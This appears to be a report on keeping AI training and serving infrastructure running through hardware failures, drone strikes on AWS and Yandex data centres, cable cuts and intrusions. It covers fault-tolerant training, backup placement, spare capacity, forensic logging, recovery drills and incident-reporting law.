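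A second approach avoids reloading anything. Many failures leave the hardware usable, for example when a memory error kills one program. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures, and another of 256 GPUs in which restarting the programs could resolve 73%. Leto keeps the weights in a separate program's memory, along with enough redundant data to rebuild damaged pages, and has a second training program waiting to take over. On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems.

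| System | GPUs | Productive time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam's training run | 6,144 | 77%, and 92% after fixes | Measured |
| Meta, ordinary recovery | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Measured |
| Meta, ordinary recovery | About 100,000 | 44% | Calculated from measured failures and recovery |
| Meta, separate replicas | About 98,000 | 80% | Calculated from measured recovery |
| Leto | 131,072 | Over 95% | Simulation of failures that leave hardware usable |

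The first row, from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), suggests that a careful team can lose a larger share of its time on a small cluster than Meta did on a cluster five times the size. The 77% covers 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster did other work, and rises to about 83% if those 1.7 days are excluded.

Lee and colleagues project that a training run on 600,000 GPUs would have a failure every five minutes and need more than an hour to restart, so an ordinary run would make almost no progress. They propose giving each group of chips some of the other groups' data, so that the surviving groups can fill in for a lost one. In simulations, this finished training 40% to 50% sooner than duplicating all the work, but it still took two to three times the computation of an unprotected run.

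Resuming a job on the same machine with its memory intact also preserves anything an intruder left there. Where sabotage is a real possibility, the recovery software needs a second mode that moves the job to freshly checked machines and loads a signed checkpoint.

### Training that can lose a site

Meta's replicas still exchange gradients at every step, so they need very fast links between nearby buildings. A family of methods called DiLoCo loosens this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, say 24, without contacting the others. The software then compares each site's weights with the shared weights from the last exchange and averages the differences:

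change = average over sites of (last shared weights − site's new weights)

It uses this average like a gradient to update the shared weights. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates, gives much better models than plain averaging. A later version cuts the weights into pieces and exchanges one piece per step, which avoids a burst of traffic every 24 steps.

In both versions, as in ordinary training, every site had to wait for the slowest. Google researchers removed the wait in April 2026 with the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026). A central program called the syncer collects pieces of the weights from whichever sites are ready, merges them, and sends back the result. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. Sites that have processed more text have more influence on the merged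 weights. A site that has been away for a long time copies the current state from another site and rejoins.

They simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average, and counted the share of the cluster doing useful work.

| Simulated chips | Ordinary training, full restart | Ordinary training that continues on fewer chips | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
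| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The models performed about as well as those from ordinary training. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained in eight groups at the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. Results were similarly close for models of up to 9 billion parameters, the largest size tested. In a test with chips of different speeds, merging whatever arrived first without waiting for the rest cut a small model's average on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for late arrivals brought it back to 37.0.

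If the sites exchange one of 24 pieces at each ten-second step instead of everything, the trillion-weight model needs about 67 gigabits per second rather than 1.6 terabits. An ordinary long-distance link can carry that, so the method suits sites as far apart as Wisconsin and Georgia. The SL5 draft's limits on traffic from the buildings that hold the weights remain an obstacle, because 67 gigabits per second is enough to send out the whole model in about four minutes.

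The evidence for very large runs has gaps. The failures were simulated on a real deployment of thousands of chips, and the leading models are far bigger than the 9-billion-parameter model tested. The outcome depends on which site's update arrives first, so two healthy runs will differ. Google records the order of events so that it can replay a run exactly. An operator who relies on exact repetition to find faulty chips or sabotage also needs to keep this record and protect it from tampering. The experiments covered chips that stop or run slowly, but not sites that send corrupted weights. Such a site would pass the corruption on to all the others, so the syncer should check each contribution before merging it.

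Losing a site would then slow the run without stopping it. Losing one of eight equal sites would cut the speed by an eighth. Fairwater's two sites are unequal, and based on Epoch AI's power estimates, a run that lost Atlanta would continue at about 37% of its former speed.

### The strikes in the Gulf

Cloud providers divide a region into availability zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that customers who spread their work over several zones can keep running if one fails. The AWS region in the United Arab Emirates had three zones when drones struck it on 1 March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of them offline, along with one zone of the neighbouring region in Bahrain.

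While only one zone was down, AWS said customers using several zones were largely unaffected, according to Cyber Security News (2026). AWS also warned that new machines in the healthy zones might start more slowly because so much work was moving there. Once the second zone failed, spreading work within the region no longer helped. Three large banks, the ride-hailing service Careem and several payment companies reported disruptions.

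Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that AWS gave priority to restoring storage and DynamoDB, the database at the centre of its 2025 outage, because many other services need them. Engineers wrote software workarounds that did not require the buildings to be fully working, but some services could not return until crews had repaired the fire and water damage. Securiti, an AWS customer, reported in *Major Service Disruption* (2026) that AWS was still limiting traffic to its storage service on 10 March.

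In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each.

On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its redundancy was built to withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Those who lost data permanently had their only copies in the damaged places, including some who had followed the usual advice and kept copies in several Bahrain zones.

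### Yandex and MiroHost

Seven months later, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in four days. Kommersant's *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026) gives their capacity as about 12 MW at Sasovo, 63 MW at Kaluga and 40 MW at Vladimir. Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely, and Kaluga stopped in part. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* says Yandex had five data centres. It cites an insider who told the news site The Bell that losing one was tolerable, losing two was serious, and losing three could threaten the core services.

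Yandex's taxi, payment, email and music services failed, as did shops and websites that rented its cloud. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports that Yandex told cloud customers the remaining set-up was "unstable" and advised them to use other recovery plans. Yandex arranged for three rival clouds, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to take its customers quickly. A week after the Vladimir strike, the same attacker hit a data centre belonging to VK with a drone, though VK reported that its services kept running.

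On 2 December, Yandex described its recovery, as reported in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, but key services were not fully restored until the end of October. The company's file storage service kept copies of each file at different sites. Staff spent several weeks rebuilding racks of drives and piecing together damaged files. By the end of November they had restored access to 99.99% of the data and had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was lost.

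Cloud customers did less well. Yandex recovered 97.16% of their data but permanently lost the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform, according to Stolyarov's *Russia's Yandex says nearly 3% of cloud customer data lost after attacks*. Customers who used the company's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex now turns on backup by default for new machines, though customers can turn it off, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026).

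Accounts differ on whether Yandex's AI hardware was damaged. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) repeats a report by the news site T-invariant that the cooling system, which blew outside air through the halls, drew in soot and caused widespread short circuits. Yandex said the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them. No one outside Yandex can confirm which account is right, but soot damage is plausible enough that sites cooled with outside air should be able to close their intakes when they detect smoke.

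A strike on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost while staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Scientific American*, reports that only about one in 20 customers were affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said this had meant roughly doubling the available capacity.

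| | AWS in the Gulf | Yandex | MiroHost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites damaged at first | 3, in two countries | 3 | 1 |
| Spare capacity | Other AWS regions, for customers who moved there | Its remaining sites, rival clouds and a new zone | Three countries abroad, reserved beforehand |
| Result | Two regions mostly offline six months later | Key services back within weeks | About 1 customer in 20 affected |

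MiroHost lost one site while the others lost several, and a web host is easier to move than a cloud with hundreds of services. The one-in-20 figure also comes from the company. Even so, of the three, only MiroHost had paid for enough capacity outside the attacker's usual reach before the attack.

### Where to keep the copies

The three Yandex sites were in different regions of Russia, so a single fire or power cut would probably not have affected more than one, but the same drones could reach all three. Operators should keep copies far enough apart that no single plausible event could hit both. In a war, this means keeping one in another country that the attacker has reason to leave alone. A site's other customers can also make it a target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim.

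Waiting for a copy 100 kilometres away to confirm each change adds about a millisecond of delay, and waiting for one 5,000 kilometres away adds 50. A service that waits for the distant copy responds more slowly but loses nothing if a site disappears, while one that does not wait can lose the last few seconds of changes.

For each kind of data, planners therefore limit how much recent data the service may lose and how long it may be down. The following limits might be reasonable for an AI service.

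| Data | Acceptable loss | Acceptable downtime | Where to keep copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the model in service | None | Minutes | On disk at every serving site |
| Accounts and permissions | Seconds | Minutes | One nearby that confirms each change, one far away |
| Users' conversations and files | Minutes | Hours | Far away, updated continuously |
| Training checkpoints | A day | Days | Another site, daily |
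| Training data | A day | Weeks | Another site, as data arrives |

Weights are the easiest to protect from loss because they rarely change, but a company following the SL5 draft would have to send checkpoints of its most secret models by courier. At least one copy of everything should also be out of reach of the main system's administrators, so that an attacker with one stolen login cannot delete every copy.

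The safest place for a backup may be abroad, but many banks, hospitals and government agencies have to keep their data inside their own country. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes customers who could not legally move their data to a working region in March and had to wait. The UAE later allowed some organisations to move data abroad while AWS made repairs. Permission granted after a strike helps only if the data still exists, so it's better to agree on an emergency exemption in advance. Storing an encrypted copy abroad and keeping the keys at home may satisfy some regulators, although the keys then need their own backup.

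Contracts offer little comfort either. After the second strike Yandex added drone attacks to the events for which its user agreement excludes liability.

### Protecting the building

Data centre security standards mostly concern intruders on the ground. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, told Stokel-Walker that operators can build screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn of drones. Stopping them is harder, because aviation law usually forbids private companies to jam them or shoot them down, and some new drones send no radio signals to detect or block.

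Screens are worth buying for parts whose loss would stop the whole site, above all those with long delivery times. Stronger protection quickly becomes expensive. Officials in the UAE have suggested building underground and placing anti-drone systems beside data centres. Olshansky doubts that any physical protection is practical in a war zone, because no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit. He would rather have two copies than one well-guarded one. That advice is harder to follow for AI sites, because duplicating a campus of GPUs costs much more than duplicating a web host.

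### When a cable breaks

Copies stored abroad are useful only if the network can reach them. At the start of October 2026, a submarine cable between the Philippines and Singapore failed. Globe Telecom lost international bandwidth, and some customers had slower service while it rerouted traffic, according to Daily Tribune's *Globe taps backup links after cable break* (2026). Another provider, Converge, moved most of its affected traffic to Bifrost, a newer cable, and reported minimal disruption, although Daily Tribune's *Converge limits impact of Singapore cable outage* (2026) says some customers had trouble reaching services hosted in Singapore.

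Globe said on 3 October that the repair would take a few weeks. Tamil Murasu's *பிலிப்பீன்ஸ்* reports that the telecoms company Infinivan announced the same day that the faulty section was fully repaired. The two companies may have meant different sections. An operator planning for a cut should assume that repairs will take a few weeks.

Two separate undersea cables can still share a landing point. Business Standard's *An oceanic task* quotes a retired Indian admiral who says about 13 of the country's 18 cables come ashore along six kilometres of beach in Mumbai. Cables contracted from two different companies could easily both land there, so the buyer should ask for maps of the physical routes and landing stations.

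The capacity needed on the second route depends on the work it carries. Almost any surviving cable could carry a language model's answers to a million readers. Keeping a distant copy of users' files up to date takes more, and training across sites with DiLoCo would take tens of gigabits per second. After a cut, the operator can pause the training traffic first, with little effect on users.

### How much spare capacity

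Suppose N equal sites share the work. If one disappears, the other N − 1 have to carry all of it, so the operator needs extra capacity equal to

1 / (N − 1)

of normal demand. To survive the loss of k sites at once, it needs k / (N − k).

| Equal sites | Extra capacity to survive losing one | To survive losing two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Impossible |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |

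A company with five sites that wanted to survive the loss of three, as Yandex had to, would need 150% extra capacity. Having more and smaller sites reduces the spare capacity needed, but the AI industry is moving towards fewer and larger ones. Unequal sites need more spare capacity than the table suggests, because the others have to be able to replace the largest. If one service ran at both Fairwater sites, Microsoft could guarantee only 37% of their combined capacity, which is what would remain after losing Atlanta.

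After the October strikes, Russia issued a decree on 2 November that requires all commercial data centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for a list of approved services. The three Yandex sites made up about 115 MW of a national total of roughly 1,800 MW, or 6%, so the reserve would in principle be large enough to replace them. It would help an AI service only if the reserved machines had suitable chips.

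AI chips make spare capacity unusually expensive. Each gigawatt of AI data centre costs at least $50 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* estimate carried by Hindustan Times. A company that needs one gigawatt across five sites would spend about $12.5 billion more to keep that capacity after losing one site. Buying replacements after an attack isn't a realistic alternative. Kommersant's source said Yandex's hardware could take up to six months to arrive, and The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) adds that suppliers thought large orders before the end of 2026 nearly impossible. Renting is also uncertain, because all the customers of a damaged region look for machines at once. An operator who wants rented capacity in an emergency has to reserve and pay for it beforehand.

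The cheapest way to keep reserve capacity is to run work that can be paused. Suppose a company has two equal sites and splits each evenly between serving users and research, roughly as OpenAI split its computing in 2025. If it lost one site, it could halt all research at the other and still serve every user without buying spare chips. The research would be set back by weeks or months. The plan also works only if the surviving chips can run the service, the weights are already on site, and each training job can save a checkpoint and release its machines within minutes.

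### Running on less

When even that isn't enough, the operator has to cut features in an order it chose beforehand. Yandex's payments team restored access to money, transfers and payments first, and loans and transaction histories later. Its taxi service improvised, and drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message. The taxi service has since prepared three modes for different levels of remaining capacity. In the most restricted one, the app only has to find a driver and pass on the order.

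An AI service could cut back in a similar order:

1. Stop research, testing and jobs for which nobody is waiting.
2. Shorten answers and limit how long the model reasons before replying.
3. Send routine requests to a smaller model.
4. Limit free accounts, then ordinary paid ones.
5. Keep full service only for users who would come to serious harm without it, such as hospitals and emergency services.

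The third step can save a great deal. If a smaller model needs a fifth of the computing per request and takes 60% of the requests, the load falls to

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52%

of normal, so a service on two equal sites could lose one and come very close to answering everybody. The smaller model has to be loaded, or at least stored, at every site, and it needs the same safety testing as the large one. Each surviving site also needs a firm cap on the traffic it accepts, so that the displaced users do not overload it.

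The operator should tell users when the model has changed. A hospital that has checked only the large model's advice on drug doses may prefer an error message to an answer from the small one. The operator can let such customers choose in advance between a weaker model and no answer.

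## Detecting attacks, restoring trust and testing the defences

An operator that has lost half its capacity needs to find out whether somebody broke in before it restores the damaged machines, however urgently it wants them back. Otherwise, an intruder who still has a working login will come back along with the machines. The investigation can take far longer than the repair.

### Why attacks and accidents look alike

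A large technology failure hit the United States on every weekday from 12 to 17 November 2026. The organisations involved each gave a separate cause, according to IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A defect dating from July, exposed by a shift in traffic |
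| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Two sites flooded the network with data, one of them after router work |
| 13 November | Workday, a maker of personnel software | A recovery test that touched live databases |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Patching during maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that hackers caused any of the outages. Senator Josh Hawley was unconvinced, saying that if this was all coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", The Straits Times reported.

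Whether he was right depends on how often such outages happen. If newsworthy outages happened independently on 10% of weekdays, four in a row would occur about once in 44 years. At 20%, it would be about once in three years. Reporters also look harder for outages after a big failure. United Airlines had one on 16 November that lasted about 30 minutes and delayed fewer than 150 flights, and few people would have noticed it in a quieter week. Even if the outages had a shared cause, it need not have been an attack, since the rush to patch flaws found by AI could have affected several organisations at once.

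The official denials deserve only moderate weight, though, because the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). The aviation agency, for example, is working with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing the router. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything".

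The United States had a body for independent reviews, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025 and has not replaced them. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage. Two bills introduced in autumn 2026 would create a successor, and one of them includes subpoena power. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January.

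Spain's blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how long a serious investigation can take. In Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, Rafael Narezzi, head of the London firm Centrii, says a panel of 49 experts took eleven months to conclude that oscillations, voltage control and protective equipment were to blame, and that there was no cyberattack. The power plants that disconnected first had kept no recordings, so the investigators had to estimate what set off the collapse.

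Narezzi uses grid batteries to show why an attack is hard to tell from normal operation. Owners earn money by switching batteries from charging to discharging in under a second, so a hostile switch looks normal. He suggests looking for batteries at several sites that amplify an oscillation instead of damping it. A badly tuned controller does the same, so investigators would also need to know whether anyone had changed the tuning and who could send commands to all the sites.

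The value of any piece of evidence depends on how much more often attacks produce it than accidents do:

odds of attack afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence in an attack / chance of it in an accident)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of an attack rather than an accident start at 1 to 99. A sudden loss of power that is equally likely in either case leaves the odds unchanged. If investigators then find an unapproved shutdown command, which they would find in half of all attacks but only one in 200 accidents, the odds rise a hundredfold, to about even. An operator should therefore focus on records that would differ between an attack and an accident.

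### What to log, where and for how long

| Question | Record | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the command? | Commands and logins on the control plane, management network and plant controllers | Operator, equipment makers, maintenance companies |
| Did anyone approve the change? | Approvals, matched against the changes software finds on each machine | Operator |
| What was the machine running? | Attestation reports and firmware versions | Operator, chip maker |
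| What left the building? | Time, size and destination of outbound transfers | Operator, network provider |
| What went into the model? | Data batches, code versions and checkpoint hashes | Training team |
| What happened physically? | Voltage, current, coolant flow and door records | Operator, utility |

Recorders at the grid connection should take thousands of samples a second and save the minutes around each disturbance. Spain's grid oscillated at 0.63 hertz before it collapsed, and a meter that took one sample a second would have shown this as 0.37 hertz. It would also miss a 50-millisecond voltage dip 95% of the time. The recorders also need synchronised clocks, or investigators will spend weeks arguing about the order of events.

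Logs kept only on the machine that produced them are of little use, because an intruder with administrator rights can edit them. Each machine should send its records within seconds to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. Different administrators should run the store, and a second copy should be kept at another site. Software can also include the hash of each entry in the next one. If somebody outside the company receives the latest hash every hour, any later change to an older entry will leave the chain inconsistent with the hash they hold.

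Other companies hold many of the records. Narezzi expects the command logs for a fleet of grid batteries to be spread across a dozen private firms. Similarly, an AI company that rents its data centres depends on its landlord for logs, and the landlord depends on the makers of its pumps and UPSs. Contracts should require suppliers to send their logs continuously, because a supplier may have deleted them by the time anyone asks.

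Logs have to be kept for at least as long as an intruder may go unnoticed, plus the time an investigation takes. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group, spent ten months inside a small utility in Massachusetts. With an investigation as long as Spain's, which took eleven months, the total is 21 months, so two years of logs would be just enough for a case like that. But CISA reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American networks for at least five years, and covering an intrusion that long would take six or more years of logs.

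Keeping everything that long would be expensive. If 100,000 servers each produced a gigabyte of logs a day (an illustrative figure), they would fill 36 petabytes a year. Logins, commands, approvals and hashes might come to a hundredth of that, or about two petabytes over six years. An operator could reasonably keep the full logs for 90 days and the smaller set for six years.

### Responding in the right order

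The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) divides the response to a disruptive attack into three stages: the first hours and days, a return to the minimum the organisation needs to operate, and a longer rebuild. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* summarises the advice. For an AI computing system, the work might go in this order:

1. Contain the intruder without destroying evidence. Staff disconnect suspect machines at the network switch but leave them powered on, because a restart wipes the memory, which may contain the only copy of the intruder's program. They copy the memory and then cancel all the stolen logins together, since closing one route at a time gives the intruder a chance to use the others. They discuss all this on a channel outside the company's own systems, where the intruder can't read it.
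2. Decide what may keep running. A service can continue if its machines share no administrator accounts with the suspect ones and their software matches the approved versions. Large outbound transfers should stop immediately, because nobody can undo a theft. The person who decides should not be the one whose revenue depends on the service.
3. Find the last state that is known to be sound, counting back from the earliest trace of the intruder and not from the alarm.
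4. Rebuild the machines. Guidance from the UK's Department for Education, written for schools, recommends starting from known good images and validated backups, then checking that important files are intact. An AI server also needs fresh firmware on its management controller and network card. The account system, build server and control plane come first, because a clean server that takes orders from a compromised control plane will not stay clean.
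5. Re-check every model that the company trained or changed since the intrusion began.
6. Reconnect in stages, starting with one cell and a small share of users, and watch for signs that the intruder is back. The Local Government Association, which advises English councils, says no system should return to live use until staff are confident it is secure, even if that slows recovery.

Rebuilding takes longer than people expect. If a team can rebuild 200 servers at a time and each batch takes an hour, 10,000 servers take 50 hours, assuming the images are ready and the verifier works.

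### An intruder found after 30 days

Suppose an alarm goes off on day 30, and the logs show the following.

| Day | Event | In doubt from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The intruder logs in with a stolen developer token | The token and everything it could open |
| 3 | The intruder reads the store of service passwords | Every password and key in the store |
| 8 | The intruder takes over the server that builds software | Every program built there since |
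| 12 | The company installs one of those programs on its training cluster | Every checkpoint saved since |
| 18 | The company releases a small model made from the day 14 checkpoint | That model, and any data it has written or screened |
| 30 | A login from an unfamiliar machine sets off an alarm | |

The last sound checkpoint is from day 11. The stolen passwords may have let the intruder edit stored files, so staff still have to compare the checkpoint's hash with the record that two people signed that day. If the company kept only 14 days of logs, the earliest trace would date from day 16, and the company would restart from day 15, three days after the suspect program was installed.

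Returning to day 11 throws away 19 days of training, so it's worth checking first whether the program was altered. If the company uses reproducible builds, engineers can rebuild the program from reviewed source code on a machine the intruder never reached and compare the result with the suspect file. A match would show within hours that the program wasn't altered. The signed hashes then rule out later edits to the checkpoints, leaving only the training data to check.

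If the files differ, or the build is not reproducible, the team can use the clean program to re-run parts of the training and compare the results. If each step takes ten seconds and a full checkpoint is saved every 1,000 steps, 19 days divide into 164 stretches of just under three hours. If the altered program changed every step, re-running a single stretch will show it. If it acted in only one stretch, re-running ten of them, which takes over a day, has a 6% chance of finding it. Re-running all 164 takes as much computing as training again from day 11, so a company that needs certainty may as well retrain from there.

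The company should replace every credential in the store and any created with them. It should also recheck signatures made since day 0. Even if the signing keys are safe inside their hardware, an intruder who controlled a signer's laptop could have displayed one file and had the signer approve another.

The earlier version should replace the model released on day 18, because tests for hidden backdoors are too weak to clear the newer one. The provenance records will show which training sets the day-18 model wrote or filtered, and any model trained on those sets is in doubt too.

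The outbound records help the company work out whether the weights were stolen. If a physical limit held the link to one megabit per second, at most 292 gigabytes could have left between day 3 and day 30. That is far less than a two-terabyte model but enough for a copy compressed to a tenth of that size, so the company can't rule out theft.

### Testing before it matters

The NCSC advises organisations to practise switching to backup systems, shutting down and restarting, and rebuilding from backups. It considers realistic simulations more useful than discussions around a table.

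Failure drills can start small, with engineers stopping one server, then a rack, then the control plane of one cell. They write down what they expect to happen beforehand and halt the drill if errors pass a set limit. Any difference between the forecast and the result is usually the most useful finding. Drills can also cause outages. On 13 November, during a test of Workday's recovery site, services there connected to the live databases, and Workday had to shut customers out while it checked the data. A recovery site under test should have no network route to live data.

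Companies need to practise restoring backups at full size. Sending ten petabytes of users' files over a 400-gigabit link takes 56 hours, so a company that promises to restore them within six hours needs about 3.7 terabits per second. A test with one terabyte finishes in 20 seconds and would not reveal this shortfall.

Repetition matters too. If n drills in a row succeed, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with that record (at 95% confidence) is

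1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successful drills in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |

One successful site switch-off a year is weak evidence that failover is reliable. If the cells are alike, operators can gain more confidence by failing over one cell every week and using the annual test to look for problems that appear only at full scale. The annual test should cut the site off abruptly, because moving its users out beforehand would not test a sudden loss. The first test could run at night and later ones at the daily peak.

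Independent attackers can test whether the defenders notice tampering. They start with one stolen login, or with an insider's access, and plant harmless changes: an old firmware version, an altered training setting, a checkpoint with one edited weight, or a wrong threshold on an uninterruptible power supply. Only a few executives should know the dates. If the defenders find 14 of 20 changes, their detection rate is 70%, but with so few changes the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 88%.

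### What to measure and what to ask to see

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Detection time | From the earliest trace to the alarm |
| Containment time | From the alarm until the intruder's last login stops working |
| Recovery time | From the start of the outage until users have normal service, for each function |
| Capacity recovered | Share of normal work done after an hour, a day and a week |
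| Unexplained changes | Changes found on machines with no matching approval |

An operator should report the time taken to find the cause of a disruption, the time taken to restore service and the available capacity together, giving the worst case as well as the typical one. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers found the cause in 50 minutes, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. The operator should measure capacity by completed work, because a server can be switched on without responding to requests.

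A reviewer who relies on policies and presentations will learn mostly what the company intends. It's better to choose the sample and watch.

| Claim | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| "We keep logs for two years" | Everyone who logged in to one server's management controller on a date 23 months ago |
| "Our suppliers share their logs" | Last month's remote commands to one cooling controller |
| "We can rebuild any machine" | A rebuild of a server the reviewer picks, with its attestation report at the end |
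| "Our backups work" | A timed restore of a checkpoint the reviewer picks, with a matching hash |
| "We can lose a site" | The graph of completed requests from the last switch-off, with its date and hour |
| "Outsiders test us" | The testers' full report, next to the defenders' alarm log for the same days |

### Who must hear about an incident

| Who has to report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
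|---|---|---|
| US listed companies, to the financial regulator | Four business days after deciding the incident is material to investors | In force |
| Cleared US defence contractors, to the Department of War | 72 hours | In force |
| US critical infrastructure companies, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | Final rule under White House review |
| EU essential and important entities, to national authorities | Alert in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report in a month | Depends on each country's law |
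| UK essential services and cloud providers, to their regulators | 72 hours | In force |
| UK data centres above a size threshold | 24 hours, then a full report at 72 | Bill before Parliament |

Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes the two US duties already in force. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA creates a broader duty. Its rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026), and nobody has to comply until then (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). CISA estimated that the proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. They would also have to preserve incident records for two years, according to Poireault (2026), in *US*. This requirement helps only if the company still has the logs when it discovers the incident. Meanwhile, CISA has added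 more technical detail to its reporting form, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

Reporting deadlines start at different points under US and EU rules. The American deadline starts when a company reasonably believes that somebody has endangered its systems "without lawful authority". A company that mistakes an attack for a fault would therefore have no deadline until it changed its mind. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, the effect on users can also start the deadline. The Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026) explains that an outage of 20 or 30 minutes can be enough for digital services, as can a suspected malicious act that compromises data. Because attacks and accidents look similar at first, the European approach is more likely to alert the authorities to an attack while the evidence is fresh. It also produces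 many more reports of ordinary faults.

The Dutch law took effect in August 2026. France's National Assembly passed its version in November, but the two chambers still have to agree on a text, according to ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general models to protect those models and the infrastructure they run on, and to report serious incidents.

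Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres with at least 1 MW of computing load, or 10 MW if a company uses the site only for itself (Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. Fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (Mondaq, *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). The bill may not take practical effect until about 2028 (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026). The government is also considering near-miss reporting (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). These reports would be particularly valuable here because a failed attack often leaves better evidence than a successful one.

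A separate British offer, the Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, helps "strategic" sites get grid connections if they meet above-baseline security standards and share information with the NCSC, according to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026).

American AI data centres have no comparable security standard. The American Security Project found no federal rule requiring background checks for their staff, except at sites that host federal systems. It also says companies rarely report physical intrusions.

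### Whether to call AI critical infrastructure

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognises 16 sectors, and AI is not one of them. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the 17th. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, including models and chip manufacturing.

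Supporters of designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector point out that no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on an AI data centre. Designation would give the sector a lead agency, bring it intelligence about threats, and let the government identify the few companies whose failure would do the most harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that AI meets CISA's four tests for a sector: it performs a common function, its loss would be debilitating, existing rules are inadequate, and coordination would help.

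The third test is the hardest to pass. In 2024 the White House declined to designate space systems, partly because they already belonged to many other sectors, and turned down the bioeconomy because its risks were not distinctive enough. AI data centres already depend on the energy and communications sectors, and their owners mostly belong to the information technology sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel elsewhere. That is a good argument for treating models differently, but a weaker one for the buildings, which lose power and cooling in the same ways as other data centres.

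Designation as critical infrastructure could also duplicate existing duties. Microsoft has raised this objection in Britain, where it wants an unfinished bill to exclude data centres that serve only an already regulated cloud. Designation may change little by itself. Britain declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but their cybersecurity duties still depend on that bill. In the United States, the American Security Project's plan assumes that CISA gets more money and staff.

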